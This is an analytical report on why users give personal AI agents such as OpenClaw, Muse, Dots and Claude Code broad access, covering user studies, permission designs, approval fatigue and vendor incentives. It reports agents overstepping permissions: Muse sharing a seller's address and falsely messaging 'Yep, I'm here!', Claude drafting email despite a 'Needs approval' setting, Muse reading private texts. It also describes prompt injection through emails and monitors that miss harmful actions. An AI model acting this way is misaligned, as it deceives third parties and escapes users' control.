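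The language model GPT-5 mini labelled each remaining post with a value, meaning the main thing its writer cared about, such as autonomy, privacy or cost. It also recorded which part of the agent the post concerned and whether the writer described the value as met. Removing posts that did not fit the researchers' 21 values left 73,093. Of these, 44,767 also described a result of using the agent, and each received one label for that result.

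| Main result described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

People wrote about tasks 18 times as often as about risk. When they did write about risk, they rarely described what they cared about as protected. Some of the difference between 67.7 and 10.7 percent comes from how the labels were defined. The researchers defined "risk exposure" as harm that a post reported or clearly anticipated, so a satisfied user with a secure setup would seldom have written a post that fit the label, whereas a post about tasks could be praise or a complaint.

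The percentages also do not show that individual users weighed usefulness against danger, because each post had only one result label and the two groups of posts may have come largely from different people.

Among posts about what the agent could reach and who controlled that access, 719 mainly described risk and 585 described how well the agent did its task. Users' values were met in 11.4 percent of the risk posts and 76.4 percent of the performance posts. The researchers read 20 excerpts from each set and found that people who wrote about risk mostly described the access they had granted, not damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

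This suggests that many worried users had not yet been harmed, or did not know that they had been. A stolen password may go unnoticed for months, and a user who does notice may not want to discuss it on Reddit. The study therefore can't show that broad access was safe. Ma and colleagues considered the access itself a disadvantage for these users, even when nothing had gone wrong.

After a failure, people often kept using the agent but changed how they used it. They tried another model, moved the agent to another computer or gave it easier tasks. Users complained about cost more often than about risk. One user found that the agent was checking 48 times a day whether it had anything scheduled, using an expensive model each time.

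Some users kept giving OpenClaw more access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Another, who had no coding knowledge, wanted it to open programs and search the web by itself.

### How far to trust the study

The researchers counted posts because they could not reliably identify individual users, so an enthusiast who posted often could be counted many times, and someone who uninstalled OpenClaw without posting about it might not be counted at all. The posts come from the first few months of public use, so they describe early adopters who chose to write about the experience.

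The labels contain errors too. Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts, and its labels matched theirs at least 90 percent of the time for each type of label. The model did less well on rare categories, which matters for the risk label because only 2.3 percent of the posts with a result received it. The checkers could see the model's answers before giving their own, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the labels. Both choices could make the model look more accurate than it was.

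The large differences in the table would probably remain even with a moderate number of mistakes, but the finding about access and damage depends on far fewer posts. It usefully describes how worried users talked but does not estimate how many OpenClaw users suffered a loss.

### Users who limited access

One satisfied user in Ma and colleagues' study limited the agent's access by renting a server. Another user planned to process internal information only with models running on their own equipment, which would keep it from an outside provider.

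A third user let the agent find people to contact but required that "nothing sends without a human". The agent could do the research and drafting, and the user only had to decide at the end whether to send the result. The rule is similar to Willison's 2023 advice to show users each email before it goes out.

Users found limits harder to tolerate when they interrupted the work. One user asked how to stop a Mac mini from repeatedly requesting permission for tasks the user had already assigned to the agent, and thought the requests meant the setup was faulty. Another ran the agent on a computer without a screen, where its approval prompts never appeared. Ma and colleagues recommend that each approval last for a defined task and that approval requests arrive in the same chat app as the agent's other messages.

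They also recommend narrow access by default, which users could then widen. They add that their study does not show such a default would have prevented any incident. But it would have spared cautious users from assembling their own protections. The user who complained about the exposed control panel listed four changes an owner needed to make, each requiring some technical knowledge.

### Bans, subsidies and imitations

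Governments reacted within weeks. Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity and China's industry ministry issued emergency warnings, according to *SoK* (2026), and several South Korean technology companies blocked OpenClaw entirely. In March, Chinese authorities told state-run companies and government agencies not to install it on office computers. Bank employees had to report existing installations for a security review. The rules also covered personal phones connected to company networks.

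Other Chinese officials were encouraging people to use OpenClaw. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built products on it, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. At the end of March, about half of the exposed installations in CyberDesserts' count were on servers run by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The national restrictions did not apply to most of those users, so the count can't show whether they worked where they did apply.

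American companies also treated OpenClaw as both a danger and an opportunity. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared its security risk to a virus, but by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and a new foundation took over the project. Meta bought Moltbook in March. Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which adds a sandbox and network access controls for businesses that want to use the agent.

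The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with faster installation and a redesigned interface. The Register noted that the program still stored passwords unencrypted on disk. The new version was meant to attract more users, but they still had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

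## Agents for the mass market, September to December 2026

Nine days after OpenClaw 2.0 appeared, Meta released Muse, a personal agent for people who would never have installed OpenClaw. Users don't need a spare computer or the command line. They download an app or write to the agent in WhatsApp, then connect the accounts they want it to handle. Meta promises "no learning curve" in *Introducing Muse* (2026).

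Azhar (2026) reports in *Your agent, whose interests?* that Muse soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States, and Grantham-Philips wrote in October that downloads had "skyrocketed". A high chart ranking shows that many people were curious, but not how many of them connected an email account or were still using Muse a month later.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. At first, individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI called these subscribers "really eager early adopters" and said they had helped it make Dots more reliable. Cost was another reason to limit access at first, because Dots use a lot of computing power. OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 plan on 2 December, once it had cheaper models to run them on.

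A startup called Instinct offers a similar assistant that people reach by text message. In September it was invitation-only.

### What the two large companies offer

Muse is for adults and launched only in the United States, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*, though Matt Robb was using it in Toronto by the end of the month. SiliconANGLE lists the kinds of account Muse needs to do its work, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) gives the prices. The details for Dots come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

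| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month | $20 a month since 2 December, at least $100 before |
| Where it runs | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Its own cloud computer |
| What it connects to | Email, calendar, finance, health, fitness and smart-home accounts | Apps the user chooses, and websites through saved logins |
| When it asks first | Before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | Before purchases; the user defines what it can do alone |
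| How to rein it in | Disconnect a service, narrow its access or tell Muse to forget something | Stop or redirect a task, or turn off the memory it shares with ChatGPT |

OpenClaw was hard to set up, which kept out many of the people its maintainers thought should not use it. Muse and Dots have no such barrier. Ortiz, a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, clicked on the Dots tab and finished the setup almost at once. Dots then began sending unsolicited observations, which Ortiz found amazing.

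OpenAI is also changing the default for businesses. In September, Dots were off by default for its large corporate customers. Companies can now try them at no extra cost until 13 January 2027. Ortiz reports that OpenAI will turn them on by default on that date. Employees will presumably still have to connect their own accounts. But Dots will be available unless an administrator turns them off, whereas Office macros were blocked by default after 2022.

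Meta has its own reasons to make Muse popular. Muse carries no advertising, and Meta says it doesn't share people's conversations with its advertising systems. But Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Azhar sees a possible conflict of interest, because a digital butler that works well would stand between its user and everything the user buys. Meta can also train its models on what people ask Muse, unless they opt out.

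### Safeguards that come switched on

OpenClaw users had to set up an isolated environment themselves if they wanted one. Muse and Dots each come with a separate cloud computer, so ordinary users have no server to misconfigure and the agent doesn't start out with access to everything on their laptop. Like the Mac minis that people bought for OpenClaw, the cloud computer does little to protect an email account once the user has connected it to the agent.

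Muse has a second protection, called Sentinel, which checks each action the agent proposes against the permissions the user has already given. Sentinel can then allow the action, block it or ask the user. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is isolated from it, and Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period.

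A prompt injection in a stranger's email could cause Muse to try to send a private document to an outside address. If the user has only allowed Muse to read mail, Sentinel should stop the message. If the user has also allowed it to send mail, the decision is harder, because the message may look like something the user has already allowed. Sentinel restricts how data can leave, which is one part of Willison's "lethal trifecta", but how strictly it does so depends on the permissions the user has granted. Meta's launch statement gives no figure for how often Sentinel lets a harmful action through.

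Meta designed Muse to ask users about sensitive actions and to go ahead with less risky ones that they have authorised before. Its executives told Axios that asking users to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests by reflex. The research on browser warnings and Anthropic's test of approval prompts both support this. Meta's design makes prompts rarer, but someone still has to decide in advance which actions are sensitive.

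Other protections cover passwords and payments. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, in an arrangement much like 1Password's, and it can pay with a card number that works only once. The payment service, Link, also guarantees returns on eligible purchases, so a user could undo some of the agent's shopping mistakes.

Meta planned to release a version before the end of 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". That wording implies that Meta could technically access the ordinary version.

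### What a permission setting enforces

A settings page shows users what a product will ask about, but not who or what makes the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined who or what decides in five products from Anthropic and OpenAI and in 21 designs, nearly all from research papers. They tried the products in late May and early June 2026, before Muse or Dots was released, so their results show what to check in the newer agents but not how those agents behave.

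A product can enforce a permission in three main ways. It can ask the user each time. It can use ordinary code to apply a fixed rule, such as "never send email", which gives the same answer for the same action every time. Or it can have a second language model judge whether the action is acceptable. That model can interpret situations no rule covers, but it may judge the same action differently on different days, and a prompt injection could mislead it too.

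| Product | What the user could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | It created an email draft without asking, although they had chosen "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork, which works with files on a computer | Access to a folder | They could not withdraw the access within the app, and reopened sessions still had it |
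| ChatGPT | Approval of each action that needed permission | They could not approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser | No permissions for that browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Automatic review by a model, off by default | The setting applied to every tool in a session, not to chosen ones |

The Claude result matters most for the wording of settings, because it shows that "Needs approval" could mean that a model decides whether the user needs to approve. When the researchers asked Claude why it had gone ahead, it said it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log also marked the action as not requiring approval. The researchers found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool altogether. An unsent draft does little harm, and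 the study doesn't show that Claude would have sent the email.

Ordinary ChatGPT asked users about every action that needed permission, which is tiring, while agent mode offered no permission settings for its browser. Michael and Roesner found across the products that users could have control with constant prompts, or convenience with little say over what the software approved.

Twelve of the research designs reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven defined permissions in precise formal terms, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement, but none did all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial products allowed this.

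The products are closed to outsiders and change often, so two researchers trying them for a few weeks could have missed things. The companies may since have fixed some of what the researchers found. Muse's time limits and single-transaction permissions are finer than the three choices in Claude. But Meta calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests at least some of its decisions depend on a model.

### A keyboard for sale

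In late September, Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers. He reviews consumer technology for a living and told Grantham-Philips that he went into the experiment "like a guinea pig".

Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was not there. He said he found out only afterwards, when Muse told him.

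Robb posted screenshots and an angry account on the social network Threads. He complained about the address and the "lowball price" Muse had accepted, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. He and the buyer eventually made amends.

David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, points out that this reply doesn't explain what happened to Robb, but also writes that Robb's screenshots don't prove that Muse exceeded its permissions. Meta was still investigating on 28 September. By 19 October, it had contacted Robb to talk through what went wrong.

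### What had Robb authorised?

Both sides could be telling the truth. Muse may have had permission to send messages through Marketplace without Robb ever meaning to let it agree to a visit.

Michael and Roesner cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found this kind of mismatch elsewhere. Users thought they were approving one interaction, but the permission that took effect was broader. Robb's case may be another example, but public accounts don't show exactly what Muse had permission to do.

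Meta's rule about sensitive actions doesn't settle the matter either, because its two published examples are sending an email and making a purchase, while Robb was selling and the messages went through Marketplace. A program arranging a pickup might treat sharing an address as routine, since a buyer can't collect a keyboard without one. A human assistant would probably have asked whether Robb would be home.

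However, Muse's permissions do not explain why it falsely wrote "Yep, I'm here!" As Meta describes it, Sentinel checks whether an action is allowed, not whether a statement is true. A permission system could have stopped Muse from sending any message without Robb's approval, but it would not have made the agent's claims more accurate.

Singleton's statement about earlier reports is hard to assess, because Muse had been out for less than three weeks and Meta was judging its own product. Even if Meta was right every time, several users would have been surprised by something they had technically approved, which would suggest that they misunderstood it.

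After the incident, Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him first. This could work well if the instruction becomes a rule that Sentinel enforces, but if it is only another message in the conversation, it is the kind of safeguard that failed Summer Yue.

### Users who pulled back

Another user who shared Robb's story called it "dangerous and creepy" and reported deleting Muse. This person had suffered no loss and was reacting to a stranger's bad experience. It is only one case, and users who publicly quit an app are easier to find than those who quietly narrow its permissions. Robb kept the agent, at least at first, and restricted it, as many OpenClaw users on Reddit did after a failure.

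Sood suggests a narrower use of the same product. An agent could answer the many messages asking whether an item is still available, or bargain within a price range the seller has set, while the seller decides who comes to the house and when. This would keep most of the convenience that attracted Robb, and a person would still make the decision that is hardest to undo.

Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz is stricter, withholding email, banking and health records from Muse and Dots. He told CBS News that agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond what their users asked. Kovetz sees great commercial value in them but believes leading technology companies brought them to market without enough security. Meta responds to this kind of criticism mainly by listing its safeguards, and says each person decides how much access Muse gets.

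Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Both the help and the risk depend on what access the user grants. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that an agent may behave unexpectedly after someone gives it access to a large amount of personal data.

Connecting an account can give an agent more access than the user expects. Ebrahim Bagheri, the University of Toronto professor who warned that users can't take back what an agent has seen, gives the example of a credit card account in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. A user may connect it to pay for one thing, but the agent can take in the entire transaction history within seconds.

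Disconnecting an account and deleting what the agent learned from it are separate steps. A user can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete information they have already shared. Users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information. They can also tell Muse to forget specific things, provided they know what it has remembered.

People who distrust a company don't always give agents less access. Azhar questions whose interests Muse serves but uses an OpenClaw agent as a "chief of staff". Users who run an agent independently can keep their files off Meta's computers, but they then have to supply the protections that Muse includes.

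### People who never agreed

The buyer who waited outside Robb's building had received messages from Robb's account, so he had little reason to suspect that software had written them. Because someone else had given the software permission, he made a trip to meet a person who wasn't there.

Agents also keep notes about people who don't use them. In its launch statement, Meta says that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends dinner party invitations. This is useful to the host and probably to the guests, but the guests told a friend what they can't eat, not a technology company, and a diet can reveal an illness or a religion.

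Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that information about friends, family and other contacts may end up in Muse's memory in this way. The article's figure of 3.9 billion is the number of Meta's users, which indicates how far the problem could spread, not how many people Muse has notes about. An inbox also contains messages from people who have never used a Meta product.

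Even a person who refuses to use an agent is likely to write to someone who has one. Suppose 2 percent of people have connected an agent to their email, and that person emails 100 people chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them has an agent reading the messages is about 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Friends tend to adopt the same products, so the real chance would vary widely between social circles.

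An agent may also reach messages through a permission that doesn't mention them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* reports that Muse read a writer's private texts without consent. ClawBeat's *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), which summarises a Futurism article, says that Muse apparently saw the texts by monitoring notifications, and that Singleton later tried to clarify how this worked. This second-hand account of one person's complaint can't establish what the writer had approved. But phone notifications often show the first lines of a message, and someone who lets an agent read notifications may not realise that it can also see what friends write.

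OpenAI limited this risk when it let people text their Dots in October. A Dot can text only its own user, nobody else can text it, and the feature gives it no access to the user's other text conversations. Strangers therefore can't text the agent instructions, which protects the user's friends as well as the user. Other planned features would give Dots material from people who had not chosen to use them. OpenAI intends to give each Dot an email address, to which its user can forward a conversation, and is working on letting Dots join meetings to take notes and answer the user's questions privately.

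Users control the permission settings in these products, and most of the research also focuses on the user. Of the 21 designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed, those that specified a danger usually described an agent that made mistakes or followed a prompt injection. Neither happens when an agent reads a friend's confidential message because its user asked it to. Only one design was meant to keep private data from the company that provides the agent.

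Businesses have more power to object than individuals do. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents on it. Someone who doesn't want a friend's agent to read a message can only ask the friend to block the agent's access, and must first know that the friend has one.

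## Which explanations fit the evidence

Seven explanations could account for why people give agents sweeping access despite the warnings. Several can be true at once, because a person may connect an account for one reason and stop supervising the agent for another. But they make different predictions, so the evidence can favour some over others.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Users do not understand the access | People who understand it better grant less |
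| The private benefit outweighs the private risk | People grant access that saves them work and withhold access that doesn't |
| The cost falls on others | People take more care when they would bear the loss themselves |
| Default settings and setup screens decide | Most people keep whatever access the product starts with |
| Approval prompts wear people down | People refuse fewer dangerous requests as prompts pile up |
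| Protection invites more access | People grant more after adding a safeguard |
| Early adopters are unusual and gain status by going first | Later users grant less, and people who publicise their agents grant more |

### What users understand

Beginners do misjudge agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a test in which 31 people thought aloud while using two agents. Many of their difficulties came from misunderstanding how the agents worked and trusting them too soon.

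Even a careful user may struggle to tell what a permission covers. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that a limit on an agent may be a rule the model reads each time, a sandbox that might not cover every folder, or only a habit the user has noticed in the agent. Approval prompts can be just as unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

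However, some of the people who granted the most access understood the danger well. brandon.wang listed the risks accurately, Willison had warned about them since 2023, and Yue worked on making AI systems follow instructions. Ignorance of the general danger therefore explains little, though misunderstanding what a particular setting allows explains more, including Robb's surprise when Muse gave out his address.

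It isn't clear that understanding the risks better would make people give agents less access. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether developers who know more about security approve an agent's actions more carefully.

### The private sum

A well-informed user might still grant broad access because it seems worth the risk. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent saves its user 3 hours a week for 50 weeks, and the user values an hour at $30. The benefit is

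3 × 50 × $30 = $4,500 a year

Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year of an incident that costs the user $20,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20,000 = $400, so the user gains $4,100 on average. The agent would stop being worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an incident exceeded 22.5 percent.

Suppose the same incident also does $300,000 of harm to other people, perhaps because the user is an accountant whose inbox contains clients' tax records. At the same 2 percent risk, this adds $6,000 to the expected cost, for a total of $6,400. That exceeds the $4,500 benefit, but the user bears only $400 of the cost and so still has a reason to connect the agent. With these numbers, any yearly risk between about 1.4 and 22.5 percent is worth taking for the user, but not when harm to others is counted.

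Giving the agent less access changes the result. In the right-hand column of the table, which also uses invented numbers, an agent with limited access saves 2 hours a week and has a 0.5 percent chance of an incident.

| Per year | Broad access | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| User's expected loss | $400 | $100 |
| User's net gain | $4,100 | $2,900 |
| Other people's expected loss | $6,000 | $1,500 |
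| Net gain for everyone | −$1,900 | $1,400 |

Broad access saves the user an extra $1,500 of time and adds $300 to their expected loss, so the user comes out ahead even though limited access is better for everyone combined. This would explain why people keep widening access after they have seen the agent work.

Some users do behave as if they are weighing benefits against risks. brandon.wang granted permissions that made the agent more useful but withheld email, because other software already handled it well. The benefits also seem real to the people who get them. In 77.3 percent of the posts about autonomy, wellbeing or calm in Ma and colleagues' Reddit data, the writers described that value as satisfied. Users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to an Anthropic report on about 235,000 people.

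But users can't do this calculation reliably because, unlike Herley with phishing, they have no estimate of how often losses occur. The hours saved are uncertain too, since checking an agent's work takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A user who skips the reading saves more time but is less likely to notice a mistake.

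### Harm to other people

The calculation shows how harm to others can make a sensible private choice bad for society, but not that people grant access because others would pay. The user in the example would still gain after paying the full $20,000 for each incident, and might never have thought about anyone else.

There are hints that people take more care when an agent's actions affect someone they know. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes Kai, an engineer at a customer company who lets Claude Code work without approval prompts. Kai turns the prompts back on when the agent reviews a proposed code change on Kai's behalf, a task that affects other teams. But colleagues can complain about a bad review, whereas a stranger whose details leak from an inbox may never learn whose agent was responsible.

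The externality therefore explains why access can stay too broad after users know the danger. Owners of cameras hijacked by Mirai had little reason to act because most of the victims were strangers, and the accountant in the example has only slightly more reason. A rule that made users pay for harm to others would test this explanation. If users then narrowed their agents' access, that would indicate that the externality had mattered.

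### Default settings and setup screens

Anyone who accepted OpenClaw's defaults gave the agent broad control of a computer without deciding on each permission separately. Office macros also support defaults as an explanation, because blocking macros by default worked after years of warnings had not.

Claude Code tests the opposite case, because its default was cautious until August 2026, and many users got rid of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. By June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

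A safe default seems to last when few people want what it blocks. Most Office users never needed a macro from the internet, so the 2022 block didn't affect them. Every Claude Code user needed the agent to run commands, and the default interrupted them each time. A personal agent that asks about every email would have the same problem, but a default that blocked only rare actions, such as changing a bank password, might last.

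OpenAI will provide another test in January 2027, when it turns Dots on by default for large corporate customers and some employees get an agent that nobody at their company chose. If they connect as many accounts as employees at companies that opted in, the default has a large effect. If they ignore Dots, users' own reasons matter more.

### Habituation or justified trust?

Users were accepting 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts when Anthropic introduced automatic review in March 2026, according to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August the company put the figure at 97 percent. It doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so the increase may mean little.

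A perfectly careful user would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 of every 100 were harmless, so such a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. How often they refuse dangerous requests is a better measure of care. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous requests early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

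That decline is the best direct evidence that repeated prompts make agent users less careful, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how real users changed with experience. It defines a turn as the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

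| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20%, with fewer than 50 sessions | More than 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5%, with about 10 sessions | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, but experienced users still left about 91 percent of turns alone.

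The interruptions are also weak evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 percent), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17 percent). The common reasons Anthropic lists don't include the agent being about to do something dangerous. Interruptions would increase somewhat even if users were no more watchful, because a user who has turned off prompts can't stop the agent by refusing one and has to interrupt it instead.

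Some evidence points to justified trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. People also kept using their judgement when a question seemed to warrant it. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Plans appear less often and are easier to judge, although users may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

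Comparing new and experienced users can't show whether using an agent makes people trust it more, because the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked it enough to stay. They may have been more trusting from the beginning.

Both explanations probably apply, to different parts of the behaviour. An experienced programmer can be right that nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless, and have good reason to stop approving them one at a time. The same programmer may be too used to approving commands to notice a harmful one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what would happen.

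People can also defer to an agent even when there are no prompts to wear them down. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a 2026 trial in which 50 experienced analysts studied data with a coding agent. At four points they chose between two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

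Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent was not a mistake. But more than half of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. People may be similarly unaware of why they grant access, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanations they give on Reddit or in surveys.

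### Twenty students and an email

A small study from July 2026 shows what people want from an agent before they get used to it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) surveyed 64 Virginia Tech students and chose 20 of them, all studying computer science, to try OpenClaw. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes.

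The students completed the same five tasks in the same order, using made-up documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | How well it succeeded | Trust in the agent | Wish for it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
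| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the exception. OpenClaw sent it without a preview, and all 20 students called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of the task. They wanted the agent to ask first significantly more than they did for any other task. Choosing a file to submit for a grade had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before doing anything.

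Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to describe the students' dislike of the agent acting without approval, even when it had done the job well. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Robb's complaint about Muse is similar, because both people had given an agent general permission but expected a say in the particular case.

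The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. The fixed order could have affected the ratings too, and an agent that showed its drafts might not have provoked the same reaction. The researchers acknowledge these last two problems and the small sample from one university.

The results count against the idea that people are indifferent to how much access an agent has. Before starting, 15 of the 20 students were worried about security and unintended actions, and 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts. Afterwards, 18 rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. They tended to agree that they would hesitate to use it with real accounts (3.85 out of 5), but agreed more strongly that they would use it with the right safeguards (4.45).

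The students wanted more approval prompts, while many OpenClaw users on Reddit and many programmers wanted fewer. These findings are compatible because the students wanted a prompt before one email, after less than an hour with the agent, while programmers may see hundreds of prompts in a session, mostly about steps that are easy to reverse. A product that required approval only for sending messages, spending money or deleting things might satisfy both groups, at least until those prompts became frequent too.

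### Why vendors compete to ask less

Vendors have a commercial reason to reduce approval prompts, whether or not doing so is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent shows 40 prompts a day and each takes 10 seconds to answer. Its user spends almost 7 minutes a day answering them. With a rival agent that shows 4 a day, the user spends 40 seconds, and anyone who tries both will notice the difference on the first day.

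Suppose that asking less raises the yearly chance of a serious loss from 1 to 2 percent. In a year, 99 of every 100 users of the cautious agent suffer no serious loss, compared with 98 of its rival's. Hardly any customer or reviewer could detect that difference, even though the rival causes twice as many losses. The cautious company loses customers for a benefit they can't see, so it has a strong reason to copy the rival. Camera buyers faced the same problem when they couldn't tell which cameras had a secure password.

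Claude Code's changes in 2026 fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published on 24 March, called the existing default "purposefully conservative" and offered automatic review as an alternative. By 14 August automatic review was the default on most paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex had a similar optional mode when Michael and Roesner tried it. The timing doesn't prove that either company copied the other, since both had customers who disliked prompts. Kai, the engineer who turns prompts back on for other teams' code, had built a prototype to reduce them before Anthropic released its own solution.

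An agent can ask for approval less often because something else checks its actions or because nothing does. Users may find an agent with a good reviewer and one with none equally convenient. Anthropic's automatic review caught far more of the dangerous commands in the experiment than the testers did. However, Anthropic found that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company called that version a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action.

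Competition could improve safety if buyers could compare test results. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test agents against 72 prompt injections, ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's equivalent. Anthropic chose to publish a test in which its own product won, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before publication, which could have changed the result. Despite these limits, measured success rates are more useful to buyers than a promise that an agent is secure.

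### Protection as a reason to grant more

Automatic review is a protection, so risk compensation predicts that people who use it will give their agents more freedom. Anthropic promotes it partly for this reason, saying that it makes leaving an agent running for hours practical. Users at businesses that adopted it completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). But the most enthusiastic teams may have adopted it first, and doing more work doesn't necessarily mean granting more access.

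Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. This suggests that any extra risk-taking did not cancel the protection, which would mean an elasticity below 1.

The comparison includes only flagged sessions, though, so total harm could still be higher with automatic review. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, but suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million with automatic review. At Anthropic's rates of harm among flagged sessions, that would mean 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 with automatic review.

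People who bought a Mac mini for OpenClaw also fit the theory, but they may have planned to grant broad access before buying the computer. None of this evidence shows what the same people would have allowed without the protection.

### Early adopters and status

Early adopters are not typical users, and some evidence suggests that they accept more risk. For example, people with test versions of Chrome are willing to ignore malware warnings. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) cites research showing that people's willingness to share data varies widely with their trust, technical knowledge and past experience.

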